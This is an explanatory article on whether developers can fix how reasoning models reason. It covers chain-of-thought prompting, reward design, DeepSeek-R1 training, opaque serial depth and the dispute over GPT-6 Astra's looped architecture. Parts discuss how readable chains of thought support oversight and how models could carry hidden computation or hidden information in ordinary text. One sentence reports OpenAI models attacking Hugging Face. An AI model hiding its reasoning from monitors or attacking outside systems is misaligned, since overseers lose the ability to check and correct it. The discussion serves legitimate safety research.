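# Whether developers can specify how an AI system reasons, and what it means for a system to choose its own reasoning route

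## What a reasoning route is and how a developer might fix it

A reasoning route is the sequence of steps a system takes from a question to its answer. In AI the term applies mainly to reasoning models, chatbot software that writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Most problems allow more than one route, and the people who build or use a model may care which one it takes. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for caring: a right answer without an understandable explanation may leave a pupil more confused than before, and steps that people can follow may help them notice when a system gets attractive results by deceptive means.

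Real systems mix prescribed and emergent routes. A prescribed route is one whose steps a person specified in advance, in a prompt, examples, a reward or program code. An emergent route is one that training produced without anyone specifying its steps.

### From tokens to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The program may always pick the most probable token, which gives the same reply to the same text, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities, which gives varying replies. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set by training. Training starts by making the model predict the next token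 across an enormous body of text.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. "Trace" and "written route" mean the same thing. Since every token goes back in as input, the chain can affect the answer that follows it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, labels the question Q, the reasoning tokens R and the answer tokens A. In those letters, the probability that a model arrives at a particular answer is

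$$P(A \mid Q) = \sum_R P(R \mid Q)\, P(A \mid Q, R),$$

a sum over every chain R that the model could write. Many different chains can contribute to the same answer, and the total keeps no record of which ones did.

Chains of thought first became popular as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked solutions into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and large models then wrote solutions of the same form for new problems. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported that worked solutions raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to about 57% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then replaced the worked solutions with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised an OpenAI model's score on the same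 problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. Developers now train models to reason step by step. Bergmann, in *What is a reasoning model?*, dates the idea of a reasoning model to OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to the models that followed it, says that telling them to think step by step is unnecessary and sometimes hinders them.

Developers train the habit in by imitation, by reward, or by both. In supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation, they collect questions with worked solutions and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives each successive token of the solution a higher probability. *Beyond Imitation* explains that this adjustment covers every token of the reasoning and the answer, so the model learns to reproduce the steps as well. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*,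 regard such training on long chains of thought as a crucial foundation of reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. Developers often train by imitation first and then by reward. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes the imitation stage as teaching the format of reasoning and credits the reward stage with the jump in problem-solving ability. The imitation stage is optional. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that skipped it.

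### One question, two routes

How many of the integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?

Route A uses addition and subtraction. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both, so adding 33 and 20 counts them twice. The correct total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

Route B counts in blocks of 15. From 1 to 15, seven numbers qualify: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. The pattern repeats in every block, so the six blocks up to 90 contain 42. Five more qualify from 91 to 100 (93, 95, 96, 99 and 100), for a total of 47.

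Someone who sees only "47" cannot tell which route produced it, or even whether that route was sound. A model might count 34 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, subtract 6, and arrive at 47 because the two errors cancel. Real models do this at least occasionally. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, another Google model, had reached the correct answer, and found two that had done so by coincidence. Uesato and colleagues therefore measure two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, which a computer can count by comparing strings. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step in the solution, which they needed human annotators to identify.

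Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, start from the idea that a complex problem "typically admits multiple different ways of thinking". They drew 40 reasoning chains per question at random and found that, after correction for length, the model gave them similar probabilities. That is partly a sign of weakness, since some chains were bad and the probabilities hardly separated them from the good ones. But it also means that these models had a range of routes available before anyone tried to fix one, with none clearly more probable than the rest. A program that always picks the most probable token would hide this range, because it would produce the same route every time even if no developer had prescribed it.

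### What there is to fix

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer the divisibility question by Route A. The developer might want to specify the wording of the trace, the method of solution or the computation inside the network. They might also want to specify how much the model reasons.

The wording can change while the method stays the same. Route A can be written in three English sentences, in one line of arithmetic, or in Chinese. Wei and colleagues tested how much such differences matter for prompting. Three of them independently wrote solutions to the same example problems, and one of the three also wrote a terser version. Every set raised LaMDA's accuracy well above its accuracy with a prompt that contained no reasoning. Some developer interventions affect almost only the wording. When training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the proportion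 of words in the chain that belong to the target language. A model could earn the full reward with either Route A or Route B.

Routes A and B differ in method, which a developer can describe in more or less detail. "Count both groups and subtract the overlap" specifies Route A, but it leaves open whether to begin with the 3s or the 5s, and whether to get the 33 by dividing 100 by 3 and rounding down or by listing multiples. A longer instruction could settle those points but would leave smaller ones open. Any prescription of method stops at some level of detail and leaves the steps below that level unspecified.

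The computation inside the network, or computed route, is harder to access. A model might write out Route A even though its parameters had stored "47" from a near-identical exercise in the training text, in which case the written steps would describe a calculation that had not produced the answer. Wei and colleagues valued the chain of thought as a window on a model's behaviour, but wrote that fully characterising the computations behind an answer "remains an open question".

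The amount of reasoning can also vary. A model can stop after one line, go on to check Route A by Route B, or run through all hundred integers. A tight length limit rules out the full list but doesn't determine whether the model uses Route A or Route B. Length is also no substitute for content, at least in the models of 2022. Wei and colleagues prompted models to write dots in place of the reasoning, one for each character in the necessary equation, and accuracy was about the same as without the dots. Those models had not been trained to use such filler, so the result doesn't show what a network could learn to do with it.

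### How firmly a developer can fix it

"Specify" is also ambiguous. It can mean making a route possible, making it likely, enforcing it, or verifying that the model took it.

Asking for a route works only if the model is able to carry it out. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, worked solutions in the prompt helped only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and scored worse than they did without any reasoning. A smaller model asked for Route A might write sentences that look like Route A but contain the wrong numbers. The threshold applies to the models of that time, and later training methods have moved it.

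Most of what developers do makes a route more likely. The instruction "count the multiples of 3, then the multiples of 5, then subtract the multiples of 15" raises the probability of chains that follow Route A. Fine-tuning on a thousand solutions in that style would raise it further. In both cases other chains still have some probability, so a developer who runs the model a million times should expect to see a few.

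Enforcing a route means making the alternative impossible, which usually takes ordinary program code. A developer could have a program ask the model three separate questions (how many multiples of 3, how many of 5, how many of 15) and do the final arithmetic itself. The overall procedure is then Route A whatever the model replies, though the model may get each number in any way. Kojima and colleagues used a milder form of enforcement. Their code called the model once for the reasoning, then called it again with that reasoning followed by the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". This guaranteed that some reasoning text came before the answer, but it didn't determine the steps.

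Developers can also enforce limits on how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers a cap on the total number of tokens, and warns in its current developer guide that a reply may hit the cap before any visible answer appears. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, describes a way to switch reasoning off. A reasoning model's trace is ordinary text between special marker tokens, so software can begin the model's reply with the marker that closes the trace, and the model then continues straight to the answer. But Ronacher, a software developer writing from his own observation, reports that some older models with reasoning disabled wrote their working into a command for an outside tool instead.

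Verification is about what a developer can find out, and either verification or control can exist without the other. A reader can recognise Route A in a trace even if nobody asked for that route. A developer can also make Route A almost certain to appear in the text without being able to confirm that the network computed the answer that way. A company's claim that it "specifies how its model reasons" is therefore incomplete unless the company states which object it fixes and how firmly. The same company might enforce a maximum length, make English wording very likely, and know almost nothing about the computed route.

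### The levers

Developers have seven main levers on the route.

- A prompt can ask in plain words for a method, a style or a number of steps.
- Worked examples, whether in the prompt or in a fine-tuning set, give the model a pattern to continue.
- An outcome reward makes chains more probable if they end in the right answer, whatever their steps.
- A process reward makes chains more probable if a grader approves of the steps.
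- An effort setting makes a model reason more or less before it answers.
- Surrounding code can split a task into several calls, run many attempts and compare them, or cut an attempt short.
- The architecture, meaning the layout of the network itself, limits how much computation can take place between one written token and the next.

In the usual version of a process reward, the grader judges only whether each step is correct and does not prescribe the route. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first step that stated something false or from which the solution could no longer succeed without going back. Every line of Route A and Route B passes under that rule. The trace with 34 and 19 in it fails, though an outcome reward would have accepted it. To favour A over B, a developer would have to write that preference into the grading instructions. Imitation of worked solutions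 is more prescriptive in this respect, because a training set that contains only Route A solutions favours Route A, even if no one intended it to.

Surrounding code can also raise accuracy without constraining the route. The procedure of Wang and colleagues takes the 40 chains for a question, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With PaLM 540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. On the divisibility question, 47 might win with 20 chains that took Route A, 12 that took Route B and a couple in which errors cancelled out. The code would count them all equally.

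## What theory says the reward and the architecture leave open

Training on an outcome reward, much like majority voting, counts only the final answer of a reasoning chain, not the steps that led to it. Training will still favour one route over another in some cases, and the mathematics of the reward shows when. The mathematics of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, shows how much a model can compute before it has to write something down.

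### When a reward on answers favours a route

The sum in the previous section ran over individual chains. Group together all the chains that follow the same method, and it runs over routes instead. With x for the question, y for the answer and z for the route,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

The first factor is how often the model takes route z, and the second is how often that route ends in answer y.

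In the earlier divisibility question, Route A adds the counts of multiples of 3 and of 5 and subtracts the overlap, while Route B counts in blocks of 15. Suppose a model takes A on 80% of its attempts and B on 20%, and each route gives the correct answer, 47, 90% of the time. The model is then right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90% of the time. It would also be right 90% of the time if it took A on 20% and B on 80%. A reward of 1 for "47" and 0 for anything else therefore has the same average under both mixes, so training that maximises the average reward does not favour either mix.

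Now suppose that B ends in 47 only 60% of the time. The model is right on 84% of attempts if it mostly takes A and on 66% if it mostly takes B, so training will push it towards A. An outcome reward distinguishes routes only by how reliably they reach the right answer, so a route that a pupil could follow has no advantage over one that nobody could follow unless it gives the right answer more often.

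Equal reliability doesn't guarantee that training will preserve the original mix. Each training batch contains a limited number of sampled chains, and the B chains in it may happen to contain more errors. The update then makes the model less likely to sample B in the next batch. These chance differences cancel out on average across runs, but a developer usually sees only one run, which can drift far from an even split by luck.

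### Four samples and a bonus

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used to train DeepSeek-R1. For each question the model writes a group of chains, and a grader gives each chain a reward r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for every chain i:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that chain and a negative one lowers it, more strongly the larger the number.

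Suppose the group has four chains: two by Route A, both right, and two by Route B, one right and one wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right chain gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, or −1.73. The advantages sum to about +1.15 for Route A and −1.15 for Route B, so the update makes Route A more probable, although nobody specified that route. If all four chains had been right, every reward would have equalled the mean and the update would have favoured neither route.

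A developer who wants Route B could add a bonus for it to the reward. The table gives the advantages of the same four chains under four reward rules.

| Reward rule | A, right | A, right | B, right | B, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a right answer | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| The same, plus 1 for using B | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| The same, plus 0.6 for using B | −0.14 | −0.14 | +1.54 | −1.26 |
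| The same, plus 1 for using B if the answer is right | 0 | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |

With a bonus of 1, Route B gains as much as it lost before. But the rewards are now 1, 1, 2 and 1, so a wrong answer by Route B gets the same reward as a right answer by Route A. The update therefore discourages both equally.

A bonus of 0.6 avoids that absurdity. It still slightly favours Route B because it exceeds the 0.5 gap in reliability between the routes in this group (A was right every time and B half the time). A flat bonus must exceed this gap to reverse the preference, so any bonus that does so moves the model towards the route that fails more often. Giving the bonus only for right answers never rewards a mistake, but a bonus of 1 only makes the routes tie, and a larger one again favours B and lowers accuracy.

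Rewarding a model for following a prescribed route lowers its accuracy whenever that route is less reliable than the one it would otherwise take. If the two are equally reliable, a tiny bonus is enough to make the model switch, and accuracy doesn't fall. Any gap in reliability can also shrink, because the model may get better at the prescribed route with practice. However, the grader has to recognise the route from the text, so the bonus goes to chains that look like the prescribed route.

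### The starting model's habits

The algorithm can only score chains that the model writes. If a Route C never failed but the model took it only once in 10,000 attempts, it would appear in about one of every 625 groups of 16 chains. Until it appears, neither its reliability nor any bonus for it affects training.

A simplified model shows how strong this dependence is. Give each route an adjustable score θ, and let the probability of a route be proportional to $e^{\theta}$. Write $q_z$ for how often route z gives the right answer and J for the model's overall share of right answers. Raising a route's score then changes J at the rate

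$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_z} = p(z \mid x)\,(q_z - J).$$

The bracket is positive for routes that do better than the model's average. The factor in front is the probability that the model already takes the route. For the same J, the push towards a flawless route is a thousand times weaker if the model takes it once in 5,000 attempts than if it takes it once in five.

Common routes therefore start with an advantage over better but rarer ones. This is true even for a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped the imitation stage, because its starting network had already learned habits from a large body of text. A developer who wants an unusual route would normally have to make it common with worked examples or a prompt, then reward it.

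Real chains are less rigid than those in the simplified model. Routes share steps, and a chain might use Route A and then check the result with a single block of 15. If such checks increase the reward, training makes them more common, and the model may eventually sample a full Route B that it almost never wrote at the start. The equation leaves out this gradual assembly, through which even a route that is absent at the start may appear later.

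### Why long calculations pass through the text

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom, each layer passes the result of its computation to the layer above, and the top layer yields the probabilities for the next token. Within a layer, an operation called attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but it can return from a high layer to a low one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom.

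This limits serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the one before, much more than parallel computation. For example, a network can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds rather than about a thousand successive steps, by adding 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of the results, and so on. Other problems seem to allow no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, which a shallow computation can't do in general if some widely believed but unproven conjectures hold.

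*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows, however, that a small increase in depth can matter a good deal. Its example is the problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Under similar conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for inputs of every length, but one whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can. Because logarithms grow slowly, a fixed number of layers is a limitation on long inputs but may be enough for short ones.

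Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the general argument quantitative. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. To calculate it, one describes the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and marks the points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of precomputed answers would count as a shallow computation.

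Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network in practice, but any valid circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, each at its maximum text length. A larger model doesn't always have a higher bound, since an illustrative model with 91 billion parameters, only some of which are active for each token, had a bound of 4,096.

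These bounds limit where a reasoning route can run. If a problem takes a million operations that must be done one after another, a Gemma 3 model can't do them all between one token and the next, so part of the work has to go through the text. The divisibility question needs so few sequential operations that the architecture doesn't require any written steps.

People may be unable to follow a model's reasoning even when it passes through text. The calculation depends on which points are counted as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that deciding this involves judgement. They also note that a transformer could in principle carry hidden information in ordinary-looking text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes the more specific rule that tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human material such as text or code. Under that rule, the tokens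 still count as readable after reward training has made the chain of thought illegible in practice.

### What loops do to the bound

Some designs send information from later layers back to earlier ones without writing it out. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs a token through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next one. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay for general readers, gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. Its effective depth is 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8, but it stores parameters for only four layers.

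Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the bound grows for several designs, and Redwood Research supplied the rule for loops. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent one token). The expressions give growth rates without constants.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) |
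| Looped transformer, all layers run r times | r L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network that passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Model that reasons for N steps in hidden numbers instead of words | N L (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit from L, T and D |

Redwood Research also gives an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer with width D and a text of T tokens. It multiplies the number of layers by (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. For a hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the result is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running all the layers twice gives 17,200, slightly more than any open-source model that reasons in words has reached by Redwood's count. A thousand steps of reasoning in hidden numbers would give 8.6 million.

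Sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once, so looping by itself is no more opaque than adding layers. Depth is easier to increase by looping, though, because raising the loop count requires no new layers.

The rule for loops also assumes that computation starts over at each token. In some looped designs, the early passes on one token can use the results of later passes on the previous token. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token, so its depth grows with the length of the text even if each token gets only a few loops.

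### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face in July.

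A looped transformer does additional computation before each token, but it can still write a chain of thought. Astra does, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes examples. Kahn therefore overstates the change by describing the final answer as the only readable text that a looped transformer produces.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the "depth of the computation graph" of its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay written the day after the press report, argues that this is reassuring because it suggests Astra is still a fairly shallow network that has to use its chain of thought for complex tasks. *The Specter Of Neuralese* interprets the statement as an appeal to the precedent that developers had been adding layers for years and nobody had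 complained. Pachocki's statement is compatible with looping but doesn't confirm it, and he gave no figure for GPT-4. It is also unclear whether he measured depth for one token or for a whole reply, which matters if hidden results can pass between tokens.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also sets out objections that would hold even if the figure is accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI had kept a setting low that it could easily raise. Huginn, an academic looped model, offers some precedent, since it averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. But larger looped models have used fewer loops. The largest published so far used two, according to a literature summary that the essay's author obtained from an AI model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worried more about imitation,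 and told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

People also disagree about how low a bound on serial depth must be to be useful. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed counting a system as reasoning mainly in text if no hidden path exceeded 100,000 serial operations. Geoffrey Irving, who had consulted specialists in circuit complexity, replied to this kind of reasoning that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is very low.

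An estimate in the essay suggests that doubling the number of layers could matter. It draws on earlier experiments that measured the difficulty of problems a model can solve without written reasoning by how long a person would need to solve them. In those experiments, models with 1.3 times as many layers could solve problems that would take a person twice as long. If that relation held up to twice as many layers, the time would be multiplied by about six. The author has limited confidence in the 1.3 figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

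An outside tester then tried to probe the claim with arithmetic. Each model had to follow several variables through a long list of small calculations, such as b = b − d, and reply with only the final number, without written reasoning. The lists Astra could complete half the time were about four times as long as those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as those for GPT-4. The tester later found that on some long, simple lists Astra could predict the result by statistical shortcuts without doing every step. On new versions built to defeat the obvious shortcuts, its lead over the other models fell to roughly a factor of three. The test was informal and did not include other companies' newest models. It also measured only performance, from which a network's depth cannot be inferred.

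More systematic tests also found a large jump. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the system card, estimated that without written reasoning Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 sets of tasks and estimated a range of 8 minutes to an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That estimate is fragile because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and the central figure fell from 150 minutes to about 19 when the testers added ten imaginary sets of harder tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all.

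Another result from the same testers weakens any inference from performance to depth. They added a string of 500 counting numbers, unrelated to the problem, to the prompt, and Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics without written reasoning rose by about 12 percentage points. In an ordinary transformer, extra tokens like these allow more parallel computation but hardly any more depth. Some of what looks like long hidden reasoning may therefore be parallel computation instead of a long chain of sequential steps. But if Astra passes hidden results from token to token, the extra tokens could also add depth, and the test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

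OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for Astra's greater control over its own chain of thought. It associates that control with the model's growing ability to answer without written reasoning, but this association doesn't explain where the ability came from. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is compatible with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. Outsiders can't decide between the two accounts without knowing the loop count and what passes between tokens.

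### Which route a given model takes

Even with a full description of Astra's architecture, we couldn't determine which routes it takes. A bound on depth can rule some out, because a model that answers without writing anything can't have used a serial computation longer than the bound. But a model with a depth of several thousand operations could still work out the divisibility question by Route A or Route B, or recall the answer, before writing anything.

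The circuit depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, so it does not depend on the route a particular network uses. Two networks of the same size that always give the same outputs have the same circuit depth, even if one uses Route A and the other Route B. Average outcome reward is also the same for any two routes that are right equally often. Finding out which route a particular model has learned requires experiments on trained models.

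## Training experiments on answers, steps and examples

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of an emergent route. DeepSeek-AI made it by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (a network that has had only its initial training on text), with rewards alone. *DeepSeek-R1* says the developers left out worked solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

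The developers put every question inside a template, a short text stating that the assistant first thinks about the problem and then answers, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The template fixed the tags and the order but included no advice on method, such as checking results or trying an alternative. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against a set of tests. To score format, it checked that the reasoning was inside its tags.

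Training lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The chains grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and explored other approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek-AI adopted the phrase "aha moment" for a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training.

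The developers attribute the growth in response length solely to the model's own adaptation, but they also set the maximum length. When they doubled it from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. The cap therefore affected how much the model reasoned, though nobody told the model how to use the extra tokens.

The algorithm may also have added some length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO, the algorithm that compares each chain with the others in its group, usually divides a chain's total push by its number of tokens. Longer wrong chains are therefore penalized less per token. A wrong chain with an advantage of −1.73 gets −0.0173 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but −0.00173 if it is 1,000 tokens long. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, a small model's wrong answers became considerably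 shorter and its accuracy did not fall.

It is unclear how much of this applies to R1-Zero, because the formula DeepSeek-AI published for it does not divide by length. Also, the bias favours short chains among correct answers, but Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers to a set of competition problems were about eight times as long as its base model's.

### What DeepSeek prescribed for R1

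R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version intended for the public, DeepSeek-AI therefore specified more about how the model should reason. The developers collected thousands of example traces in a natural, conversational style and trained the base model to imitate them. They then applied reward training, adding a reward for staying in the target language. They followed this with another round of imitation, which included material other than reasoning, and a final round of reward training.

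DeepSeek-AI compared training with and without the language reward and found that the reward slightly lowered performance. The earlier arithmetic on bonuses gives reason to expect some loss. The developers kept the reward because people prefer traces they can read.

In the final round, DeepSeek-AI also used neural networks as graders. The helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness grader scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace. Training therefore put some direct pressure on the content of R1's chain of thought, which it had not done for R1-Zero.

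### Was the checking there before the rewards?

DeepSeek-AI credited the reward training with producing R1-Zero's new behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any reward training, on 500 competition problems with the R1 template. A fair number of its responses already contained self-questioning or rechecking, with phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". This was more frequent in R1-Zero's responses, so the reward training had amplified an existing behaviour.

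Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. But a model may be more likely to recheck a calculation that is already going wrong, so reflection could help and still be associated with wrong answers.

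Reflection can appear while a model is still in its initial training on text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at this stage by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer, adding the word "Wait," and checking whether they recovered. It found such recoveries consistently during this training. *SRPO* (2025), however, found little evidence of checking at the start of reward training and clear reflection and backtracking later on. These findings are compatible, because a habit can be too rare to notice in ordinary samples and still appear when prompted.

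The best evidence that the starting habits matter comes from an experiment that changed them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and had identical reward training, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

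The researchers looked for four behaviours in the traces: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training began. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on traces that contained these behaviours and repeated the reward training, after which Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

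In one variation, traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help Llama, so the benefit did not come from longer responses alone. In another, traces that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Because these traces contained no correct solutions to copy, Llama must have gained from the pattern of reasoning.

Training with the reward then reinforced some of the behaviours in the examples more than others. When the examples contained all four, backtracking and checking became more common while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common, although nobody had asked for this. Early in training, Qwen commented on its attempts in words, for instance that a product was too high. Later it still checked candidates against the target, but it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked.

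### The history of one word

That is a reason for caution about studies that count words, but they can trace a habit's origin more precisely. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed the word "wait" through the training of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They found 18 cases where developers applied reward training directly to a base model that rarely wrote the word. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. The exception, a model built on Qwen3-4B, wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens.

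By contrast, when developers fine-tuned 14 models to imitate reasoning traces, 13 adopted the word, though none of their base models had used it. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers published every stage of its training, the word was almost absent after the main training on text. It appeared about four times per thousand tokens after a later stage that included reasoning traces. Reward training then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4.

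Training examples had given OLMo-3 at least the vocabulary for checking before the reward stage, though the checking looks emergent to someone who sees only that stage. It is also doubtful that "prescribed" is the right word, since the developers could have included the example traces without intending to teach this particular habit.

Worked examples can start a habit, but whether it survives depends on the rewards that follow. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reward training, the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, but it never wrote the word in more than three million tokens. A control with a much higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to be brief did not explain the change. The developers of OLMo-3 had used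 a different recipe, and in their case the word became more common.

When a model still writes "wait", the word can indicate an error. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions that were correct so far, along with copies containing one arithmetic error, and let it continue. Before reward training, it wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. After training, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, so the model had become better at reacting to errors but slightly more prone to false alarms.

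Measuring the behaviour itself is harder. In an audit of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, human experts found that the share containing a real revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over the reward training, while a language model acting as judge found that it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about the many studies that use such judges. Gandhi and colleagues used a model judge to label behaviours, though their main result, Llama's score after priming, doesn't depend on the labels.

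### Can rewards produce a route the base model lacks?

Habits such as rechecking are only part of a route. Researchers also dispute whether reward training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, but a large k also captures problems that the model solves only rarely. For example, a model that finds the right route on 2% of attempts will nearly always fail on the first, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

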